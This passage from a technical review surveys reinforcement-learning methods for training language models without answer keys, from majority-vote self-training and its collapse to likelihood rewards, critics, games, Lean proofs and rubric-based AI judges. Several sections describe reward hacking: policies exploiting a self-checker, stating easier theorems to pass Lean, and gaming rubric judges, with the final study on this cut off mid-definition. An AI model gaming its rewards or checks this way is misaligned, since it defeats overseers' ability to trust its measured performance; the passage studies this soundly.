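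Seven models is a small sample, though. Three collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 110, so the measure may do little more than separate weak starting models from strong ones. He and colleagues also describe it as needing no answer key, which is true of the training, but defining the collapse step requires one because the rewards must be compared with the correct ones.

### Why more problems can make it worse

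Training was much less likely to collapse on small sets of problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and consistently collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of one competition test also raised scores without a collapse, which supports the way people usually apply TTRL.

They suggest that a model trained on a few problems overfits to those problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had drifted about half as far from its starting distribution as it had with 512 problems. Its scores on other competition problems improved even when they chose 32 problems on which nearly every vote was wrong. This gain on a Qwen model closely resembles the gains from random rewards, so the wrong labels probably didn't cause it.

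If training sharpened each problem separately, the number of problems shouldn't matter. Ding's explanation is that problems interfere with one another because they share the model's parameters. In this simplified model, problem i has log-odds

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all of them and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v might represent a preference for a certain format or number. With F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the average change is

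dzᵢ/dt = (η/N)F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where η is the step size, N is the number of problems and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all of them. The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows down as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The shared term doesn't slow down, since every problem contributes to it.

For example, suppose the model gives answer A a 60% probability on half the problems and answer B a 60% probability on the other half. The pushes on the shared parameter are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random noise then raises the probability of A to 62% on the first half and 42% on the second, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so the shift towards A grows.

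If the model had favoured its answers with 90% probability, a similar shift, to 91% and 11%, would give pushes of +0.067 and −0.076, and the shift would shrink. The changeover comes at about 79%, where F is largest. So there is a race between the problems becoming confident in their separate answers and the shared shift dragging them all to one answer. With more problems, each takes longer to become confident, and the shift has more time to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

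N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial noise, a is the starting log-odds of the favourite answer and F* ≈ 0.096 is the peak of F. With λ = 0.1 and favourites that start at 62%, simulations put the threshold at about 536 problems. (Ding chose that λ, so the number doesn't confirm He and colleagues' result at 512.) Halving λ roughly quadruples the threshold. In simulations where every favourite started well above 79%, no problem changed its answer, even with 16,384 problems.

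Ding then tested the theory on a small Transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. One version runs the network a second time with the two halves swapped and subtracts the result, which cancels any general preference for one answer. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias back in. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common as the number of problems grew and when the starting model was less confident. These results support the proposed mechanism.

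The numerical predictions did worse. Ding simulated each condition using measurements of the network before training. In 71% of cases, the simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulations were better at ranking conditions by risk, though one network that was predicted to almost never collapse did so in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different arbitrary rule. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but not established explanation of He and colleagues' result.

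### Buying a few true answers

Wrong labels seem to cause most of the harm when a model trains on its own majority votes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on majority votes but masked the wrong ones, and training stayed stable. Masking them requires the answer key, so this method can't be used on tasks without one.

A developer may still be able to pay for some true answers, and must then choose which ones to buy. Wang and colleagues compare the GRPO advantages that a group of rollouts gets from the vote, Ã, with those it would get from the true answer, A. They measure the value of a label as the distance between the two, ‖A − Ã‖.

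Suppose five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, two are correct and one gives a different wrong answer. The distance between the advantages computed from the majority vote and those computed from the true answer is 5.3. If none of the eight were correct, scoring against the true answer would give every rollout an advantage of zero, and the distance would be only 2.8. A true answer is therefore most useful when some rollouts reach it but the vote selects a wrong one.

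The developer can't calculate this distance before buying the true answer, so the CARE method estimates it. CARE trains two small classifiers on the answers already bought, one to estimate whether a vote is right and one to estimate the distance. It trains the model on the votes that the first classifier rates most likely to be right, buys true answers for the doubtful problems with the largest estimated distances, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks. The two columns before the full answer key show results when the developer buys true answers for 20% of the samples.

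| Model | Before training | Votes only | Random 20% bought | CARE, 20% bought | Full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.89 | 23.18 | 22.86 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.72 | 32.03 | 32.15 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.39 | 36.52 | 35.46 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

Getting answers for randomly chosen problems was no better than getting none, because the wrong votes on the other problems remained in the training data. Even choosing problems by the true distance gave only 39.51% on the largest model when all the other votes stayed in. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from dropping votes it flags as unreliable. Wang and colleagues say they aim to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run. If the table reports that accuracy, these figures don't show how far the other methods later fell.

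### Spotting trouble without any answers

Lin and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the true answers. They first used an answer key to track three models' accuracy on individual problems from two benchmarks during TTRL. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably before training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average scores can hide these losses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems.

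Their warning sign is the flip rate, which measures how often a problem's majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It is high while samples are split among several answers and drops once one answer dominates. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it dropped. The drop also came before test accuracy visibly fell, so a developer would have had some time to act.

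Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while a vote is unstable. It also gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and it often skips problems where a once-contested vote has settled. Compared with TTRL, it raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the Qwen2.5 model went from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more problems out of 30.

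With TTRL-Guard, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, which is more direct evidence that the method works as intended. But the flip rate only shows that one answer has become dominant, not whether it is correct, so TTRL-Guard will also skip some problems where training would have helped.

Better calibration might help too, since these rewards fail where the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Yeom and colleagues' version of STaR narrowed that mismatch for a Llama model, but only by training on attempts that a program had checked against an answer key.

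### Checking instead of voting

He and colleagues had more lasting success when the model checked its answers instead of counting them. They trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, prompting the model to judge whether each proposed expression used the given numbers correctly and reached the target. The accuracy of these self-assigned rewards dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checker, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true success rate rose throughout.

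Countdown suits this approach because its answers are much easier to check than to find. The comparison also used a weak baseline, an entropy reward, which is one of the kinds that had degraded faster than voting. Self-checking also requires a competent checker. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with both.

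### Models that invent their own problems

Some systems also generate the problems. In R-Zero (2025), one model proposes problems and another learns to solve them, using the majority vote among its own answers as the label. The proposer earns the most reward when about half of the solver's answers match the majority, and it is penalized for repeating similar problems. Such problems are useful for training because the solver's attempts are rarely unanimous.

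But the votes on such problems are also less trustworthy. If there are two possible answers and the solver gives each half the time, the winner is random and the average update is zero. If there are many possible answers, one that appears half the time will almost always win, but it may still be a mistake the solver makes repeatedly. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep the solver's confidence near 50%, so the labels needn't become more accurate from round to round and could easily become less accurate.

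Absolute Zero, another 2025 system, avoids this problem by inventing programming tasks and running code to get the correct results. LADDER, which trains models on integrals, checks each proposed solution numerically at sample points. In both systems, a program outside the model determines what is correct, so a mistake doesn't become a label just because the model keeps making it.

### When answers can't be matched

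Voting requires a program to check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options. For short written answers, a method called EMPO groups responses by meaning and rewards each one in proportion to the size of its group.

Majority voting doesn't carry over to the lighthouse story. When independent attempts at a sum agree, that is some evidence that the answer is correct, but a story has no correct version for the attempts to agree on. Eight drafts are eight different answers with one vote each, so none wins. A program could group the drafts by plot instead, but if the keeper dies in a storm in five of them, training would make that ending more common whether or not readers liked it.

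Confidence rewards can score any text, including a story, but they favour predictable writing. For essays, a program could extract the conclusion from each of several samples and take a vote among them. The argument would not affect the score, much as the reasoning trace does not affect the score in answer matching.

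## Can a task without an answer key be recast as one that can be checked?

Voting and confidence scores both reward a model for agreeing with itself. Another option is to replace the original task with a related one that has an outside check. A developer who can't score a story might measure how well a model's plan predicts a published chapter, whether the model can pick the better of two stories, or whether its clue wins a word game. A program can score these replacements, but each leaves out part of the original task.

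### The likelihood of a known answer

The simplest replacement starts from a trusted answer but doesn't need a program that recognises the same answer in other words. This is useful in subjects such as law or chemistry, where a correct answer is often a phrase. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The model writes a trace z for question x, and the software then inserts the reference answer y* where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after its own trace:

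R(z) = π(y*|x, z).

VeriFree rewards a reasoning trace with the probability that the model writes the reference answer after it. If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward that answer matching would give the trace. For example, if the model writes the correct answer 30% of the time after a certain trace, answer matching gives a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the others. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, so its reward is less noisy.

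The gradient is

∇J = E_z[R(z) · (∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(y*|x, z))].

The term ∇ log π(z|x) makes the trace more likely, and ∇ log π(y*|x, z) makes the reference answer more likely given that trace. Because R(z) multiplies both terms, a trace that leads to a different answer has little effect on training. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, increase the probability of the reference answer with full weight after every trace. If a trace arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, they still train the model to write 6. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches a model to ignore its reasoning.

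The VeriFree researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached about 47% with either method. VeriFree therefore seems to work about as well as a small trained verifier, without having to run one.

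However, the training set contained only answers shorter than seven tokens. Even for answers this short, a reward tied to one string undervalues other correct forms, such as 1.6 when the reference is 8/5. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics training set improved results slightly.

Methods for long texts average over the tokens, because the probability of the whole text is too small to be a useful reward. If a model gives each of a story's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.1, the whole story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

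### Predicting the next chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses published novels as reference texts. The model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then writes a reasoning trace that ends in a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the real next chapter with and without the plan, and the reward depends on how much the plan improves the prediction.

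The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. For example, a plan might lower the loss on the real chapter from 2.3 to 2.0 per token. Perplexity then falls from e^2.3 ≈ 9.97 to e^2.0 ≈ 7.39, an improvement of

I = 1 − 7.39/9.97 = 1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%.

Roughly speaking, the frozen model goes from choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step to choosing among seven.

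Actual improvements were much smaller. The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 from 2% upwards. A plan can therefore earn full reward by lowering the loss from 2.30 to 2.27. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction. Grammar and the preceding sentences probably determine most of the words in a chapter, so a plan can help predict only a few.

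The training set had 1,004 chapters from 22 books. To evaluate the method, Gurung and Lapata recruited people who work in creative writing to compare chapters written by different versions of the model. They then estimated how likely readers were to prefer the version with trained plans.

| Compared with | Overall (%) | Plot (%) | Characters (%) | Creativity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 81.2 |
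| Plans from the untrained model | 64.7 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the chapters themselves | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 84.2 |

The fine-tuned model was easy to beat because it repeated itself badly. The comparison with untrained plans best isolates the effect of the reward, but each pairing had only 20 comparisons, each judged by one reader. A fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so the 64.7% could be luck. Oddly, trained plans also helped with creativity but hardly with plot when compared with no plan.

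Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences. This gives some support for using the improvement as a reward, but leaves most of the variation in preferences unexplained. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the generated ones.

A plan earns reward only for making the author's actual continuation more likely. If a plan sends the lighthouse keeper to the mainland and the author kept him at the light, the plan will score badly even if it would lead to a better chapter. A plan could also earn reward by making fiction in general more predictable. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a term that penalises a plan for making a random chapter from another book more likely, so the plan has to help predict this particular story.

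### Working backwards from a good text

Gurung and Lapata's model has to plan without seeing the chapter. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, instead start with a finished text y and search for a trace z that could have led to it:

z* = argmin_z PPL(y|x, z),

where x is the prompt and PPL is perplexity. The search works as follows.

1. A language model drafts a plan for the prompt, divided into segments.
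2. The model reads the prompt, the finished text and the rest of the plan, and writes several more detailed versions of one segment.
3. A program tries each version in the plan and calculates the perplexity of the finished text. It keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, or the old segment if none is better.
4. The search moves to another segment and stops when perplexity reaches a target or the steps run out.

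The search changes no model parameters. Its output is a set of prompts, traces and texts for ordinary fine-tuning.

This resembles the hints in STaR, with a whole text in place of a short answer, and it has a similar weakness. A model that has read the ending can write a plan that leads there without making any of the decisions a writer would have faced. Copying phrases from the text into the plan would also lower the perplexity and so improve the score, although Wang and colleagues wrote the prompt to discourage copying.

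Wang and colleagues took prompts and texts from a Reddit writing forum, out-of-copyright books and public chatbot datasets. For the books, they used GPT-4o to write prompts that could have produced the opening paragraphs. After the search, they filtered out traces that were repetitive or still contained deliberation near the end, which left 20,000 traces for about 16,000 prompts. They mixed these with public reasoning data, mostly on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting 37,000 examples to produce DeepWriter-8B.

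| Model | LongBench-Write (very long texts) | HelloBench (story continuation and similar) | WritingBench (literature and arts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 82.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 87.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 79.4 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepWriter without the search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepWriter without phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" | 87.0 | 82.8 | 62.0 |
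| DeepWriter without the 20,000 traces and their texts | 82.9 | 73.7 | 57.7 |

AI judges gave all these scores, and such judges are known to favour their own outputs. Claude 3.7 judged LongBench-Write and WritingBench, where it also came first, though it came first on HelloBench too, where GPT-4o was the judge. Comparisons among versions of DeepWriter are less exposed to this bias and therefore more informative.

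Removing the new examples caused the largest drop on HelloBench and in literature, but it removed both the human-written texts and the traces. Training on the same texts without traces would show how much the reasoning contributes, but the experiments didn't include this test. Using the first-draft plans without the search lowered the literature score by 4.9 points, so the search seems to help. Dropping the instruction to include phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" lowered it by 8.5 points, so for literary writing, the style of the trace apparently mattered more than how well it predicted the text.

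Reasoning traces may also have less to contribute in writing than in mathematics. *R2-Write* (2026) compared existing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on WritingBench and HelloBench, and found that the gains from reasoning were much smaller than on mathematics.

### A critic that tries to identify the expert

A likelihood reward compares a plan with one text, token by token. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert examples more loosely. In its method, RARO, the policy answers a question, and a critic receives that answer and an expert's, both unlabeled. The critic then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

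The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward, τ_crit, for declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and τ_pol for a tie. With τ_crit at 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried, the critic does best to declare a tie unless it assigns more than 55% probability to one answer being the expert's. Without this option, the critic would have to guess once the two answers became equally good, and its guesses would add noise to the policy's reward.

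One language model serves as both policy and critic, and GRPO trains it in both roles. Training also includes old answers so that the critic doesn't forget earlier mistakes. Because the critic keeps learning, an exploit that works against it now may stop working, whereas a policy can exploit a gap in a frozen reward model indefinitely.

Cai and colleagues tested this on Countdown and mathematics, where they could check the answers, and then on poetry. For the poems, they used GPT-5 to judge how often the model's poem beat the expert's.

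| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B model (%) | Mathematics accuracy, 7B model (%) | Poetry win rate, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood of the expert answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO nearly matched training with a verifier on Countdown but was 8.7 points behind it on mathematics, which suggests that identifying the expert's answer is a weaker training signal when answers are hard to check. It still scored well above every other method that didn't use a verifier.

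The poetry result is a large gain over the alternatives, although the expert's poem still won or tied three times out of four. GPT-5 wasn't part of the training reward, which makes the gain more credible than a rise in the critic's score would be. But the critic gets its reward for telling the expert's poems from the policy's, and it can use any consistent difference, including length or punctuation. The policy then learns to remove that difference whether or not it affects quality. A poem better than the expert's but unlike it would be easy for the critic to identify, so the policy would get no reward for writing it.

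### Checking parts of a reference text

Another way to use a reference text is to check a few of its features and ignore the rest. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have a language model list the key points of a reference response and pick out short keywords for each one. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program looks for them in the policy's response and scores each key point by

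length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list.

A common subsequence is a set of keywords that appear in the same order in both texts. For example, the keywords for one point in a lighthouse story might be, in order, "keeper", "storm", "lamp" and "ship". A response that mentions the storm, then the keeper, then the lamp contains three of the four keywords, but at most two of them follow the original order, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. The content reward averages these scores over all key points.

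A language model also writes small programs that check the response's style, such as its length and formatting. The reward is the average of the content and style scores, so a response that scores 0.5 for content and 0.8 for style gets 0.65. These checks run without a language model during training, whereas a rubric drawn from a reference answer needs a judge to apply it.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts, with reference responses from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows its average score on five benchmarks of chat and instruction following.

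| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 12.6 |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts | 36.3 |
| Likelihood of the reference (RLPR) | 36.7 |
| Reward model | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples | 38.5 |
| Reward chain | 39.8 |

The random-reward control is useful because random rewards had greatly improved another Qwen model at mathematics. Here they added only one point, so the references must have supplied most of the gain. The method beats fine-tuning on ten times as much data by only 1.3 points, and by 0.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Two of the five benchmarks test whether responses follow explicit instructions, which suits a reward that checks length and formatting.

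For factual explanations, missing keywords often mean missing content, but a story can be excellent or dull regardless of how many of the reference's keywords it includes. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and take the best match for each point, which allows more variety but still favours the plots in the references.

### Choosing instead of writing

The multiple-choice approach has the model judge responses instead of writing them. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 prompts from preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model sees the two responses in random order and chooses the better one. The reward is 1 if it picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise, so the preference label serves as the answer key.

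A program can check whether the model agrees with the label, but not whether the label is right. Because there are only two choices, a random guess earns the reward half the time. Mahan and colleagues used much the same task to train judges, but here the aim is for the model to write better as well.

Training on choices alone didn't achieve that. The model's responses became very short, since naming A or B takes almost no text. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ordinary training with a reward model on a small set of prompts, weighted at 0.1. They compared the combination with reward-model training alone, using the same number of samples.

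| Starting model | Before training | Reward model alone | Choices plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following. On one creative writing benchmark, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.65 after the combined training, compared with 69.52 after training with the reward model alone. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, gained almost nothing on average and did slightly worse on that benchmark.

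The extra preference labels might explain the gain. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on the preferred and rejected responses using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It averaged only 33.77. But the multiple-choice run also included a small amount of training with a reward model. Adding the same amount to the DPO run would have been a fairer test of whether turning the labels into questions makes a difference.

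Judging and writing are overlapping skills, but being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. A reader can recognise the better of two lighthouse stories without being able to write either. Feng and colleagues found the reverse with summaries, where a model that wrote better ones was poor at selecting them.

### Games with a winner

Games don't need preference labels because their rules determine the score. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a simplified version of Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue. A teammate, who sees only the words and the clue, tries to guess the targets. For example, the clue "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

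If T is the set of targets, N the set of other words on the board and G the set of guesses, the reward is

r = |T ∩ G|/|T| − |N ∩ G|/|N| − |G \ (T ∪ N)|/|G|.

The last term penalises guesses that aren't on the board. If a clue leads the guesser to three of the four targets and one of the five other words, the reward is 3/4 − 1/5 = 0.55. In half the training examples, the policy gives the clue and a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash guesses. In the other half, the policy guesses from a ready-made clue.

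This check is not fully objective, because a clue counts as good when Gemini guesses the intended words from it. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier programs that played perfectly with copies of themselves but did worse with different partners. A policy trained with one guesser could likewise learn associations that work only for that guesser.

The boards also require less imagination than the full game, because each one draws its words from just two topics, such as the ocean and food. Naming the target topic will often be a good clue, although in the hardest quarter of the boards the targets also include words from the other topic.

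Deshpande and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 3,680 word-association examples and tested them on ten creativity benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on eight of the ten creativity benchmarks and became slightly worse at reasoning. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models became better at reasoning and less creative. This training therefore doesn't reliably make a model more creative, and three models are too few to establish that size explains the difference.

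Even a model that found excellent associations would have only one of the skills needed to write a story. The game doesn't reward a believable character, a well-paced scene or an ending that follows from the beginning.

### Formal proofs

Some tasks, such as settling an unproved conjecture, have a right answer that nobody knows. Once someone translates the conjecture into Lean, a proof checker can score every attempt to prove it. Training then works as in ordinary RLVR, provided the model sometimes finds a valid proof.

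Formal proofs also help people assess finished work. If a model writes a mathematics manuscript without a formal proof, a mathematician has to check the whole argument. If the manuscript comes with a Lean proof, Lean has already checked the steps, so the mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim.

Comparing a formal statement with the original claim can be difficult. For example, the claim that a − b is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, since 2 − 3 = −1. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. If a translator writes the claim using those numbers, it becomes true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The proof is valid, but it proves a different claim. In research mathematics, a similar mistake could be hidden in a chain of definitions that few people have read.

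If the policy writes both the theorem and the proof, it can hack the reward by stating a theorem that is easier to prove than the original conjecture. A developer can prevent this by fixing the formal statement in advance and having an expert check it. The expert needs to understand the conjecture but doesn't need to know how to prove it.

If a theorem is formalized correctly, checking its formal proof can establish that the theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or that the proof helps anyone understand it. Even in mathematics, therefore, a checker covers only part of what makes a good paper.

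### How closely should a response match a reference?

Open-ended writing has no equivalent of a correct formal statement, so every method has to reward a proxy for quality. The methods that use reference texts differ mainly in how closely a response must resemble them. A likelihood reward depends on every token of the reference, while a reward chain checks a small share of its words. RARO's critic can respond to any difference it detects between the response and the reference.

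Rewards that compare responses more loosely than likelihood does have done better on tasks where good responses vary widely. In Cai and colleagues' poetry experiment, the win rate was 3.9% with the likelihood reward and 25.0% with the critic. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction on general requests, with scores of 36.7 for likelihood and 39.8 for the reward chain.

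By contrast, a likelihood reward improved the stories in Gurung and Lapata's experiments, perhaps because their model received a synopsis of the next chapter, which ruled out most of the other directions the story could have taken. A poem written from only a prompt can take far more directions, so one expert poem is a poorer guide to what else would be good. This explanation would be easy to test by training the story model without the synopsis.

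Multiple-choice questions and games don't tie the policy to a particular text, so it can write something new. But they depend on a skill carrying over from one task to another. The multiple-choice results are encouraging for two reasoning models, but Codenames helps or hurts depending on model size.

The evidence for better writing also depends heavily on who judged the writing. Gurung and Lapata used human readers, but for only 20 comparisons per pair of models. The results for poetry and for DeepWriter come from AI judges, as do most of the scores in the multiple-choice experiment. These methods avoid using a judge as the main source of reward, but whether they appear to work still depends largely on a judge's preferences.

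## Can rubrics and AI judges replace a verifier?

Instead of choosing a substitute task, a developer can list what a good response to each prompt should contain and have an AI judge check responses against the list. This can work for any request that someone can write criteria for, including medical advice and essays. The reward is only as good as the criteria and the judge's reading of them.

### From a checklist to a reward

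Each prompt x has a rubric of k criteria. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the judge returns cⱼ = 1 if response y meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ.

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches an answer key, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

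For example, someone might ask a chatbot about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for saying what to do while waiting and why, and 2 for listing what to tell the paramedics. A response that meets the first and third criteria scores 7/10 = 0.7. If it also says what to do while waiting but not why, it should still score 0.7 because the second criterion requires both, but a lenient judge that counts that criterion as met would give it 1.0.

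That error can have a large effect on training. Suppose eight rollouts all deserve a score of 0.7 and the judge wrongly gives one of them 1.0. GRPO then reinforces that rollout as strongly as if it were the only correct answer among the eight.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric rewards on about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 rollouts per prompt, and its scores served as rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

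"Rubrics as Rewards" tests both the weighted sum and an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall. Compared with a judge that scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA Diamond.

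A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9 |

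Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric generated without a reference was no better than giving the judge the reference. The importance labels seem to matter little, since removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in a related test.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would score well too. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

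Rubicon, a larger system from Ant Group and its collaborators, uses thousands of rubrics. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, report that it improved creativity and writing without weakening reasoning. Its developers wrote the rubrics first, then selected or rewrote training prompts to fit them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a different method that starts from the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It raised the average score on five benchmarks from 60.7 to 65.4 and scored higher than Rubicon. But the two systems used different data and settings, so the result doesn't show which way of building rubrics is better.

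Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

### Scores and comparisons

A judge without a rubric can score each response on its own, which takes eight judgements for a group of eight. But on a ten-point scale, it may give all eight responses an 8, and then the model can't learn anything from that group.

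Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset its preference for the first response. The reward can then be the share of comparisons a response wins. This separates responses that would get the same absolute score, but it also produces winners when all eight are equally good or equally bad, and training then reinforces whatever noise or bias decided the comparisons.

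A rubric keeps absolute scoring but splits it into narrower questions. Three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2 give seven possible scores, and each point lost has a stated reason. To test whether rubrics help judges, Gunjal and colleagues took approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts and made a deliberately worse version of each. Judges of every size scored the better answer higher more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most. This is a fairly easy test, though, because nobody has optimised the worse answers to please the judge.

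### When the judge misapplies the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a policy does optimise for the judge. The researchers, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

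A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though the panel isn't ground truth.

To measure reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps after the last one, N = 1 if the training judge accepts a criterion that it rejected at the previous checkpoint, and J = 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

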